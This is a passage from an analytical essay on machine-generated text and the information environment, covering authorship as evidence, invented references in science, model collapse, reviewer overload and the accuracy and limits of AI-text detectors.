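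Unreliable sources then start using language models, and 85% of their reports are now polished. The chance that a polished report comes from a reliable source falls to 90/175, or 51%, so readers can infer almost nothing from polish. They can also infer less from a lack of polish, because the chance that an unpolished report comes from a reliable source rises from 12.5% to 40%. Someone who trusts polished reports and ignores the rest used to be right about the source 80% of the time, and is now right 52.5% of the time.

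No particular report has to be false for this to happen. The unreliable sources may be making the same claims as before, with the same accuracy, in better prose. The example assumes that models don't make these sources more accurate. If they did, the loss of the cue would matter less.

The quantity of unreliable reports is a separate problem. If they outnumbered reliable reports by three to one and only 30% of the unreliable reports were polished, a polished report would have a 50% chance of being from a reliable source. If 85% of the unreliable reports were polished, the chance would be 26%.

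Removing the unreliable reports would solve both problems, provided someone could find them. Another solution is a cue that is harder to copy. Suppose 80% of reliable reports, but only 20% of unreliable ones, come from publishers that correct their errors. If half of all reports are reliable, seeing such a publisher's name would raise a reader's confidence in a report from 50% to 80%, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Without a working cue, readers have to check the claims themselves, which is as slow as ever.

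### What authorship signals

Authorship is also a cue. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2026 that when an expert wrote a text, that is evidence that its view is worth thinking about. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes the argument at length. Schwitzgebel accepts that a good argument is good whoever wrote it, but readers have little time and often can't judge the details, so they need evidence about the quality of the evidence. Publication in a leading journal is informative for the same reason. On this view, two identical texts can deserve different amounts of attention if an expert wrote one and a model wrote the other.

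Schwitzgebel thinks that an expert who reads and approves a model's draft doesn't give readers the same assurance as one who writes the text. An expert choosing words has to think about them, but can easily let an approximate word pass when reading a finished sentence. Experts' choices also reflect sensitivities they may not know they have. He concludes that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions, though he doesn't reject every use of a model in writing.

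One commenter who had experimented with a model used to assume that a hard passage by a human author made sense and would be worth the effort of understanding, but had no such confidence in a hard passage by a model. In a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the journal editor Kenny Easwaran reported suspecting that about a dozen submissions were largely AI-written and finding only one promising enough to send to a referee. This is a little informal evidence, and it covers only the papers that aroused suspicion, so better ones may have gone unnoticed.

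Several people replying on Daily Nous saw limits to the argument. Dale Miller pointed out that publication in a top journal is such strong evidence of quality that human authorship may add little further evidence. Another commenter answered that papers in top journals still vary a great deal, and that the author has usually thought about the subject far more than any referee. Eli Alshanetsky agreed about the value of experts' wording but objected to making human authorship a condition of publication, because editors can't verify it. They would have to rely on pledges and their own sense of what sounds human, which would favour authors they already trust.

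The argument also assumes that human experts think better than language models, an advantage that depends on the subject and may not last. This assumption matters least where readers can check a result directly. Matthew Braham gave the example of the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old mathematics problem, which Levent Alpöge disproved with a counterexample found using the model Claude Fable 5. Mathematicians could check the counterexample by calculation, so its origin hardly mattered. Patrick Lin replied that philosophical arguments can rarely be checked that way, and that busy people can reasonably skip AI-written ones to save time.

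Schwitzgebel's point is about expert authors, not human authors in general. Learning that a person wrote a content farm's article on drug interactions gives readers no reason to take it seriously.

Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language’s Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, focuses more on responsibility. Readers have always been able to assume that a text came from a human mind and that its author could be challenged over it. A judge who reads a moving letter of remorse takes it as a sign that somebody feels remorse. If a model wrote the letter, that inference fails. Responsibility for a false statement in such a text may lie with the person who wrote the prompt, the company that trained the model, or the people who produced its training data.

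Srivastava proposes measuring how unsure readers are about who wrote a text, and calls the measure *authorship entropy*. The formula is *H* = −Σ *P*(*a*) log *P*(*a*), where *P*(*a*) is the probability that author *a* produced the text, and *a* may be a person, a particular model or unknown. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is one bit when a person and one model are equally likely, and zero when the reader is certain who wrote the text, even if the author is a model. A perfect label would therefore remove all the entropy without making anyone answerable for the contents.

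Accountability depends on whether somebody takes responsibility for the text. A hospital can take responsibility for a translation that none of its staff wrote, while an anonymous human author may take none. Srivastava wants a record that a person took a real part in producing a text, so that every published text has at least one accountable human. Holding publishers responsible for whatever they publish, however they produced it, would be a simpler way to achieve part of this.

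### What divides the two framings

The pollution framing and the environment framing are compatible as descriptions, because pollution has to be in some environment. Many writers use both. Levy wants to clean up the epistemic environment, and Ryan called his position epistemic environmentalism and proposed a register of polluters. Blake-Turner notes that the phrase "epistemic environment" appears in a 2018 Levy paper whose title describes that environment as "epistemically polluted".

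The two framings lead to different policies. Suppose machine-generated pages fill a search engine's results on drug interactions. People who see this as pollution will target the pages, while people who see it as a changed environment will look at the ranking, the publishers' reputations and what happens when a page turns out to be wrong.

The two framings also imply different baselines for judging the results. The pollution framing suggests that the results were cleaner before machine-generated pages arrived, and that the goal is to return to that state. But the old results already contained many bad pages from human content farms. In the environment framing, the baseline is the best results anyone could achieve now, which is fairer but harder to specify.

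The two framings' tests of success can conflict. A filter works under the pollution framing if it reduces the share of machine-generated pages, and under the changed-environment framing if more people come away with the right answer. A filter that removed accurate machine translations along with the bad pages could pass the first test and fail the second.

Finally, the pollution framing tends to place responsibility on those who produce machine-generated text or supply the models, while the environment framing tends to place it on those who run search engines, journals and other institutions. But Blake-Turner, who writes about the epistemic environment, wants people to reproach one another for sharing fake news, even when they shared it innocently. Where hardly anyone follows good standards, "everyone does it" soon turns from an excuse into a justification, and blame is one way to prevent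 that.

### The argument for each kind of measure

The pollution framing usually leads to *item-by-item measures*, which sort single texts by origin and then mark, label, down-rank or remove them. The argument for them has four premises:

1. Machine-generated text does harm by making it harder for people to form well-founded beliefs.
2. The harm follows machine origin, so that sorting texts by origin separates harmful texts from harmless ones reasonably well.
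3. Someone can establish the origin of texts at the necessary scale.
4. Acting on that information does more good than damage.

The second premise allows for exceptions, such as the hospital's translated page, as long as origin is a good enough guide to reliability. How good it is depends on who uses models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models write 80% of the reports from unreliable sources and 20% of those from reliable ones. A reader who is 50% confident that a source is reliable would drop to 20% on learning that a model wrote its report. If models instead wrote 60% of the reports from reliable sources, the reader's confidence would drop only to 43%. Even a perfectly accurate label would therefore become less useful as reliable sources used models more.

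The third premise requires more of some measures than of others. A filter for the whole web must classify almost every text, while a journal that requires authors to disclose their use of models may need only enough checks to make lying risky. Any assessment of the fourth premise has to include the harm to people whose own writing is wrongly flagged and the loss of useful machine-generated text.

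*Environment-level measures* change costs, duties, institutions or cues without having to sort each text by origin. The argument for them has three premises:

1. The harm works through weakened cues and overloaded checking.
2. Institutions can repair the cues and the checking.
3. The repair costs less than it saves.

The first premise is plausible for the polished reports, where the reader loses a way to tell sources apart. But it leaves out some direct harm. A person who follows an invented dosage is harmed by that particular text, even if every other page on the web is reliable. So the premise must mean either that most of the harm comes from losing ways to tell sources apart, or that better cues would have led the person to another page.

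Dutilh Novaes's objection bears mainly on the second premise, because people who profit from confusion will try to copy any new cue. A temporary repair can still be worthwhile, but copying it has to take more effort than it's worth. The third premise can fail even when the repair works. For example, a journal could restore the value of its authors' names by considering only papers from people its editors already know, but it would then miss good work by everyone else. Deciding what evidence other people get to see also raises questions of autonomy, so no one should do it too quickly.

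The two arguments are compatible, so a journal could both ban machine-generated papers and improve its refereeing. Both could also fail. If nobody can establish the origin of most texts, many item-by-item measures won't work, but it doesn't follow that institutions can repair the cues.

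## Whether the harm follows from machine authorship

The argument for item-by-item measures assumes that machine-generated text does harm, and that a text's origin is a good guide to whether it is harmful. Low quality and large quantity also do damage, and their effects are easy to blame on machine authorship because language models let people produce poor text with so little effort. One way to separate the three is to imagine that people had written the same texts in the same numbers. If the damage would have been just as bad, machine authorship explains at most why there are so many of these texts.

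### False statements and invented references

Most US adults think the spread of AI text is exposing them to more false information, according to a survey by Dolezal and colleagues. The researchers also looked for this effect in their sample of new websites. They used a model to extract up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online searched for evidence about them. The share of claims contradicted by the evidence did not rise with the monthly share of machine text; the correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and not statistically significant.

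This is weak evidence that the web has stayed as accurate as it was. Each checker reviewed five pages, so the study covered at most 250 pages over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. With so few pages, a monthly error rate depends mostly on chance, so only a large increase in falsehood would have shown up.

Direct comparisons of human and machine text would be more informative, but few exist. Researchers now concentrate on models' mistakes, and *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) notes that little work directly examines people's mistakes.

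*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 summaries written by doctors at a Dutch hospital with unedited summaries of the same hospital stays, which GPT-4o generated from the patients' notes. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which was which. Both kinds got a median of five out of five for correctness. The model's summaries were less complete but more concise, and the total scores didn't differ. However, both clinicians trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries for routine use and only 85.3% of the model's. A median can hide a few bad summaries, and the lower trust suggests that there were some.

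GPT-4o had the patient's notes to work from, and models do much worse without a source. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the model named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four indexes. The five models released in 2026 did this 35.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time.

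Far fewer invented references reach the scientific literature than models generate, because writers can search, check or ignore what a model suggests. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references also fail to match a database, for example because of a garbled title, so the researchers took the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of mainly peer-reviewed biomedical papers, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science preprints. They estimate that the four archives they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

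Papers with a few untraceable references became much more common, while papers in which at least half the references were untraceable became only slightly more common. So most of the authors were probably writing ordinary papers and accepted some of a model's suggestions without checking them.

Fabricated references are becoming more common. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* that found at least one in 1 of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) identifies nearly 300 papers with fabricated references from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.3% of the 2026 papers at the main computing education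 symposium had at least one.

Models are very likely the main cause of this increase, but machine assistance doesn't reliably indicate which papers contain an invented reference. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that about 77% of biomedical papers from 2025 had some help from a model. If every paper with an invented reference that the Lancet audit found that year was assisted, about one assisted paper in 350 had one. The audit surely missed some, but even if the true number were ten times as high, 34 out of 35 assisted papers would have none. A filter that targeted only papers written entirely by a model would probably do better, because Zhao and colleagues found more untraceable references in papers with stronger signs of model use.

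People also often cite real references incorrectly. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked whether cited sources supported the claims attributed to them. The studies covered about 32,000 citations published between 1984 and 2022, nearly all before ChatGPT. They found errors in 16.9% of citations and serious errors in 8.0% of citations, with no improvement over time. Serious errors were about 30 times as common as invented references were in PubMed Central in August 2025. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, and a paper can contain both kinds of error, but invented references have so far added little to the total.

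The accuracy of machine text also depends on how it is produced. *LLMpedia* (2026) compares an encyclopedia generated from a model's own knowledge with Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. On 1,000 topics, 0.8% of LLMpedia's claims and 1.8% of Grokipedia's were false when checked against Wikipedia, even though Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's. LLMpedia's makers ran the comparison themselves, but it suggests that the error rates of machine-written texts can differ by about a factor of two.

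The main cause of falsehood in machine text seems to be that nobody checked it, and an editor can look for this directly. The Prindle Institute (2026) quotes Udo Schuklenk, an editor of the journal *Bioethics*, on a suspect manuscript that got through at another publisher. Schuklenk wrote that his own publisher's automated reference check would have stopped it before peer review. Such a check works whether a model or a person made up the reference.

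### Training later models

Machine text could also do harm indirectly, by spoiling the data that developers use to train later models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degrade when each generation learns from the output of the one before, an effect researchers call *model collapse*.

A simple version of this can happen without a language model. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people, which have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 7 centimetres. She calculates the average and the spread, throws the measurements away, and draws 100 invented heights from a bell curve with that average and spread. She then does the same with the invented heights, and so on. An average based on 100 heights is typically off by 0.7 centimetres, by chance. Each round starts from the previous round's mistake, so the errors build up, and after 100 rounds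 the average is typically off by about 7 centimetres. The spread also tends to shrink, so very tall and very short people disappear from the data.

Now suppose she keeps all the heights and adds each new batch to them. The second batch makes up half the data, the third makes up a third, and the hundredth only 1%, so each new chance error counts for less. If the spread stays about the same, the expected squared error is 0.7² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), and the sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. However many rounds she runs, the average will typically be off by no more than about 0.9 centimetres.

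The second case is closer to how developers train models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that many prominent papers on model collapse assume the first case, where all earlier data disappears after each round. They also found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one of Shumailov's experiments, a small language model learned from Wikipedia text, and each successor learned from the output of the model before it. The successors' error in predicting real text rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This counts as collapse if the definition includes any loss of performance, but not if the loss has to keep growing.

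Later work mostly supports the less alarming view. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), both proofs and experiments show that adding synthetic text to the original human data keeps the drift within limits. It also cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These results are compatible because a model can stop improving without getting worse. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of large-scale training on synthetic data doesn't necessarily do harm and can help substantially if the type and proportion are right. But adding textbook-style synthetic text made models noticeably worse at predicting other kinds of text, especially when training data was limited.

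There is also some evidence against a simpler feedback loop, in which models learn invented facts from the literature and repeat them. Of the 69 passages that Topaz and colleagues used, 50 had appeared in print with a fabricated reference. The models almost never reproduced that reference, and when they fabricated one, it was usually different.

Schaeffer and colleagues worry most about the loss of rare material, which could be worst for marginalised groups. Origin matters here because text from a model leaves out some of what people would have written. But the damage comes from losing the human text, and adding machine text does much less harm as long as developers keep the human text and give it enough weight. Developers also have reason to filter by quality, since an error-filled page from a human content farm is bad training data too.

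### Search results and the answers built on them

Much machine text is on pages that few people would find by following links. Visokay and colleagues attribute nearly four-fifths of its growth since December 2021 to the two least connected groups of websites. How much of it people read therefore depends heavily on search engines and other ranking systems.

Many of these systems turn the query and each document into lists of numbers and rank documents by how similar their numbers are to the query's, which could favour machine text. *Mitigating GenAI-powered Evidence Pollution for Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection* (Yan, Qi and colleagues, 2025) cites research on news recommendation in which AI-generated items were more predictable and closer in meaning to what the system was looking for. Generated items could make up more than half of the top five results, but that figure shows a preference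 for machine text only if they made up a smaller share of the candidates.

Their own experiment tested how generated material affects the answers of programs that decide whether a news photograph has a false caption, partly by looking up related material on the web. For each caption, the researchers had GPT-4 write a short text about the subject or a piece of evidence for or against the claim, and they added generated pictures. The programs' performance fell by more than nine percentage points. In the larger of the two test sets, more than half of the written evidence was generated, and all of it was tailored to the claim, so ordinary machine-written pages would probably do less damage.

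The researchers recovered much of the lost performance by changing how the programs chose evidence. For example, they ranked written evidence by how well it matched the photograph rather than the caption. This didn't require knowing which evidence a model had written.

Long before ChatGPT, content farms made money by paying people to write pages that matched popular searches. If ranking systems reward similarity to the query, they will favor pages that match it, whoever wrote them. Models produce such pages at lower cost, and perhaps without anyone intending the match, so rankings may be somewhat biased towards machine text as such. Harm to readers still depends on whether the top-ranked pages are wrong.

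AI-generated search answers would pose risks even if people had written every page on the web. A model can introduce errors when it summarises accurate pages, a process that *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) compares to the game of telephone. Users may rarely open the sources to check. They also click on fewer results, and clicks are one of the main signals that search engines use to improve their rankings.

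### More text than anyone can check

The quantity of text does harm most clearly where experts have to read everything they receive. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the labour of writing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter. Models have reduced that labour much more than the labour of checking. A field can keep up only as long as the total effort of checking its papers stays within what its reviewers can do.

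Suppose a conference gets 1,000 papers and its reviewers have 6,000 hours in total, or six hours for each paper. If submissions double and reviewer hours stay the same, each paper gets three hours. This happens even if every additional paper is excellent, so machine text can make checking worse even when it is good.

In 2025 arXiv, the main preprint site for computer science, stopped accepting review articles and position papers in that field unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had added to a flood of papers by making them "fast and easy to write".

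Moderators catch some of the worst material. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv rejected as in those it accepted. Still, they estimate that 78.8% of invented references got through. In a set of biology preprints, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the versions that journals published. Overload may be part of the reason, but medical journals let a steady stream of citation errors through for decades before language models existed. People also wrote fake papers for sale before then. Publishers now estimate that about 2% of submissions at most journals are probably fake, according to *Fake papers abound in the literature* (2025).

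Reviewers use models too. The detector company Pangram analysed the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, and classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. It found signs of AI use in more than half. As a control, Pangram ran its detector on the conference's 2022 reviews and classed none as fully AI-generated. Pangram has a commercial interest in the result, but the figure may be too low. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* points out that some clearly machine-written reviews seem to have escaped detection.

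The 21% doesn't measure reviewer overload, though it is often taken as a sign of it. Some reviewers may have had too many papers, and others may have wanted to save time whatever their workload. The figure also doesn't show that the reviews were bad. ICLR allowed reviewers to use a model as long as they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output.

Even so, the origin of a peer review matters in itself. An editor asks for a review to find out what an expert thinks after reading the paper. If the reviewer pastes in a model's verdict unread, the editor doesn't learn this, even if the verdict is sensible, and could have got the same text without a reviewer. With submissions, by contrast, most of the damage comes from how many there are and how many of them are poor.

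### A narrower literature

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* that machine-written papers could damage the humanities even if they are good enough to publish. He expects the literature to become even more dominated by safe, technical and insular articles, which would crowd out radically innovative work. He blames both the incentives in academic publishing and the abilities language models will soon have.

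Editors could not prevent this by judging papers one at a time, because the loss would appear only in the literature as a whole. It is an accumulative harm, like the exhaust from traffic, except that each paper might deserve publication.

Nobody has yet measured this effect in the humanities. On the web, Dolezal and colleagues found that machine-written or machine-assisted pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were. Both kinds of page were still mostly unrelated to one another, with average similarities of 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where identical pages score 1. The difference may reflect who uses models. If many of the pages advertise small businesses, they will resemble one another whoever writes them. Writing style didn't become significantly more uniform as machine text spread.

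Zhao and colleagues' findings are closer to Metcalf's concern. Real researchers named in invented references had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. The real references in papers containing invented ones also tended to be to work by prominent researchers. If scholars increasingly find their reading through models, they may cite well-known people more and overlook others, even when every reference is real.

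Human authors also write safe papers, because safe papers get published. On Metcalf's argument, machine authorship adds to the harm only if models make papers more alike than these incentives already do. This is plausible, since thousands of authors rely on the same few models. Unconnected documents, for example, have all cited the invented experts Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Any such harm would come from so many texts having so few sources, so a journal that published one machine-written paper a year would face little risk.

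### Who gains from machine-written text

Anyone considering a measure against machine text also has to weigh what people would lose. Dolezal and colleagues worry about the effects of such text, but they also mention that it can help people writing in a second language or with limited literacy, summarize complicated documents, and provide translations into languages that have little written material. The Dutch hospital was interested because doctors might spend less time on paperwork.

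Machine translation can help or harm readers. Mitra and colleagues describe a study of the web which found that low-quality pages were more likely than good ones to be machine-translated into less widely used languages, probably to earn advertising revenue. Speakers of those languages may have the most to gain from good translations, since they have the least to read otherwise, but they also get more of the bad ones. Removing all machine translations would protect them from the bad pages but leave them with very little to read.

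In science, the benefits of writing with a model go disproportionately to authors who are not native English speakers. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that biomedical authors outside the mainly English-speaking countries had help from a model much more often than authors inside them. A journal that penalised every sign of model use would therefore penalise these authors more often, even if their research was just as good.

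## How well unmarked machine text can be detected

When a text carries no watermark or signed record, anyone who wants to filter, ban or label it by origin must judge by the wording alone. The leading detectors are now very good at distinguishing pages written entirely by a model from pages written entirely by a person. They do much worse when both contributed, and even a very accurate detector can't support every decision people would like to base on it.

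### Predictability scores and trained classifiers

One method uses a language model to compute how probable each token of a text is. After "salt and", a model gives "pepper" a high probability and "gravel" a very low one. Models tend to pick probable tokens when they write, so a second model will usually assign higher probabilities to the tokens of machine text than to those of human text. The average negative log probability, or surprise, is −(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*dᵢ* | *d₁*, …, *dᵢ₋₁*), where *N* is the number of tokens and *P* is the probability of token *dᵢ* given the tokens before it. Researchers often report the exponential of this average, called *perplexity*. A low perplexity counts as evidence that a model wrote the text.

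Some human writing is predictable too. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports an average surprise of 3.30 for human text in a general Czech collection and 2.14 for GPT-4o's counterparts. Human-written thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34. A cut-off halfway between the first two figures would flag most of the abstracts as machine-written.

Later methods try to correct for this. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and checks whether a model assigns the changed versions a lower probability, as it usually does if a model wrote the original. Binoculars measures how unpredictable the text is to a model and compares that with a baseline computed from two models' predictions for the same passage, so that people writing about conventional subjects are less likely to be flagged.

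The other main approach is to train a classifier. Developers collect human texts, have models write a counterpart to each, and train the classifier to tell the two apart. Matching each pair in topic and length stops the classifier from relying on either. The company Pangram also looks for human texts that its classifier mistakes for machine text and retrains it on them.

A classifier can still rely on accidental features of the data. Al Ali and colleagues trained one that was 99% accurate on texts like its training data, but it wrongly flagged two-thirds of the old thesis abstracts. It seemed to do better on essays by Czech schoolchildren, but those files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces. When the researchers replaced them, accuracy on the essays fell from 71.6% to 42.4%.

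Both approaches produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a text counts as machine-generated. A higher cut-off reduces the *false positive rate*, the share of human texts wrongly flagged, but raises the *miss rate*, the share of machine texts that get through. Readers need both rates to judge a claim that a detector is "99% accurate".

### Error rates on purely human and purely machine text

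*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by four models. The passages covered novels, news, blogs, résumés and two kinds of review. With the best cut-off for each genre, Pangram's false positive rate never exceeded 1%, and those of two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, stayed below 3%. The fourth, an older free classifier, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre.

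Those figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same passages they tested. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, Originality.ai wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human passages but missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4. Pangram and GPTZero each missed less than 3% of any model's passages and wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human ones.

The research group Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models and the detector versions available in June 2026. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words each, all written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote passages from a plain prompt, such as a request for a story about a lost dog, and others in the style of a particular author after seeing five samples.

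| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Missed, plain prompt | Missed, imitating an author | Missed, imitating a scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% | 29% |

The new models were therefore no harder to detect when they wrote in their default style. Imitation made them much harder to detect, especially in scientific prose, where Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 passages. Such misses can happen without any intent to deceive, since someone who gives a model samples of their own writing may only want the result to sound like them.

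A detector with no false positives on 495 independent passages could still have a true false positive rate as high as 0.6%, and these passages were not fully independent because each author supplied five. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) likewise reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 machine texts, but the human texts came from a public test collection that the companies may have used for training. Private documents provide better evidence. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost none of the essays from the three years before ChatGPT.

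Free detectors vary far more. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them, with default settings, on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an English editing service before ChatGPT. Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and four detectors based on simple predictability scores flagged nearly all of them. Human editors then corrected the English without changing the content. This lowered one classifier's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%.

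Short texts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence. Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero missed 13% of the product reviews under 50 words that Gemini 2.0 Flash had written, while Pangram missed 1.5%. Originality.ai returned no score for some passages that short. Many comments and customer reviews are this short. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) suggests joining several posts by the same author, which works only if one person or one model wrote them all.

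Most of these tests used English. Visokay and colleagues ran Binoculars only on English pages because it had caught just 15% of the machine text in a test covering other languages. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) introduces a new detector, compares it with existing ones in 18 languages, and reports that most of the existing ones largely fail outside English, particularly on scripts such as Chinese and Arabic. A commercial detector did much better in Czech, with false positive rates mostly between 0% and 6% on text from before ChatGPT. But it missed 35% of the texts by a Llama model, compared with 4% of similar texts by GPT-4o, so results for one company's models may not hold for another's.

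### Non-native writers

In the best-known criticism of detectors, from 2023, Weixin Liang and four colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector (Liang 2025, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*). The detectors made few mistakes on the American essays. They probably did worse on the TOEFL essays because learners use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their sentences more predictable.

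Later results are better but mixed. Al Ali and colleagues ran a commercial detector on the same essays and found that it flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, which is a large improvement on 61% but still a serious bias. Its scores barely correlated with predictability, so the original explanation no longer fits. In Czech, the same detector showed no significant difference between native and non-native writers. The non-native Czech essays were less predictable than the native ones, probably because mistakes in the language's many word endings are hard for a model to predict. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or applicants who had taken an English test, more often than others, but *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) cites another 2026 study that still found a penalty for non-native writers of English.

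The 61% figure therefore no longer describes the leading detectors. It may still be about right for some free ones, and a university can't tell which kind of detector it has without testing it on its students' older essays. Even a perfect detector might flag non-native writers more often, because more of them have a model polish their English.

### A mathematical limit and the reply to it

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that no detector can do well if machine text and human text are similar enough. They measured similarity by *total variation distance* (TV). If 30% of machine texts and 10% of human texts pass a yes-or-no test, such as whether the text contains a certain phrase, the gap is 0.2. TV is the largest gap that any such test could produce. It is 0 if models and people produce every text with the same probability, and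 1 if no text could come from both.

They measured a detector's performance by its *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. For every detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. This bound holds because the share of machine texts a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1%, a detector could catch at most 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at that false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

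The theorem is sound, but it doesn't establish how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that better models would write more like people, and they supported this with experiments in which larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, came closer to human text. Detectors' results since then suggest that this has not happened with models' default style. Epoch AI found hardly any errors of either kind on 500-word passages from plain prompts, so TV must be close to 1 for such text. Pangram missed a quarter of imitations of scientists, which shows only that TV is at least about 0.75 for those. The default style may be easy to recognise because companies train assistants to write in a particular, consistent, helpful manner. A company could lower TV by training a model to reproduce the full variety of human writing.

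Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small total variation distance (TV) for a single sample doesn't matter much if there are many samples. Suppose 60% of a model's sentences have some feature and 40% of human sentences do. A guess from one sentence is right 60% of the time. With 101 independent sentences, guessing "machine" whenever most of them have the feature is right about 98% of the time. In general, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV requires about four times as much text.

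Collecting more samples from the same source makes detection possible in principle, unless models and people write exactly alike. This helps most with a social media account that has hundreds of posts. A teacher with one essay can't ask for a hundred more, and the essay's sentences aren't independent samples, because an author who favours a feature will use it throughout. Chakraborty and colleagues also derived a version of the result for dependent samples.

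### What a flag or its absence means

With the same error rates, a detector's flags can be much less reliable when machine-written texts are rarer. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 texts are machine-written, it will flag 95 of the 100 machine texts and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so about half of its flags will be wrong.

If 90% of the texts are machine-written, the detector will miss 450 of the 9,000 machine texts and correctly leave 990 of the 1,000 human texts unflagged. About 31% of the 1,440 unflagged texts will be machine-written.

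| Machine-written share of all texts | Flags that are wrong | Unflagged texts that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 0.05% |
| 24% | 3% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 31% |

The middle row uses Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24% for the whole web in August 2026, which includes pages that a model only edited. At that level, both a flag and its absence would be informative. A moderator flooded with generated submissions is closer to the bottom row, where the absence of a flag gives little assurance that a person wrote the text. Even if the detector missed only 1% of machine texts, about 8% of the unflagged ones would be machine-written.

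### Texts with two authors

All these calculations assume that every text has a single origin. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) describes two students. One works out an argument and has a model improve the language, while the other has a model produce the whole essay. A detector may flag both essays because a model chose much of the wording in each, but it cannot determine who thought of the argument.

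Researchers had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite, to improve the prose, 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero had flagged none of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten versions and GPTZero flagged 38%.

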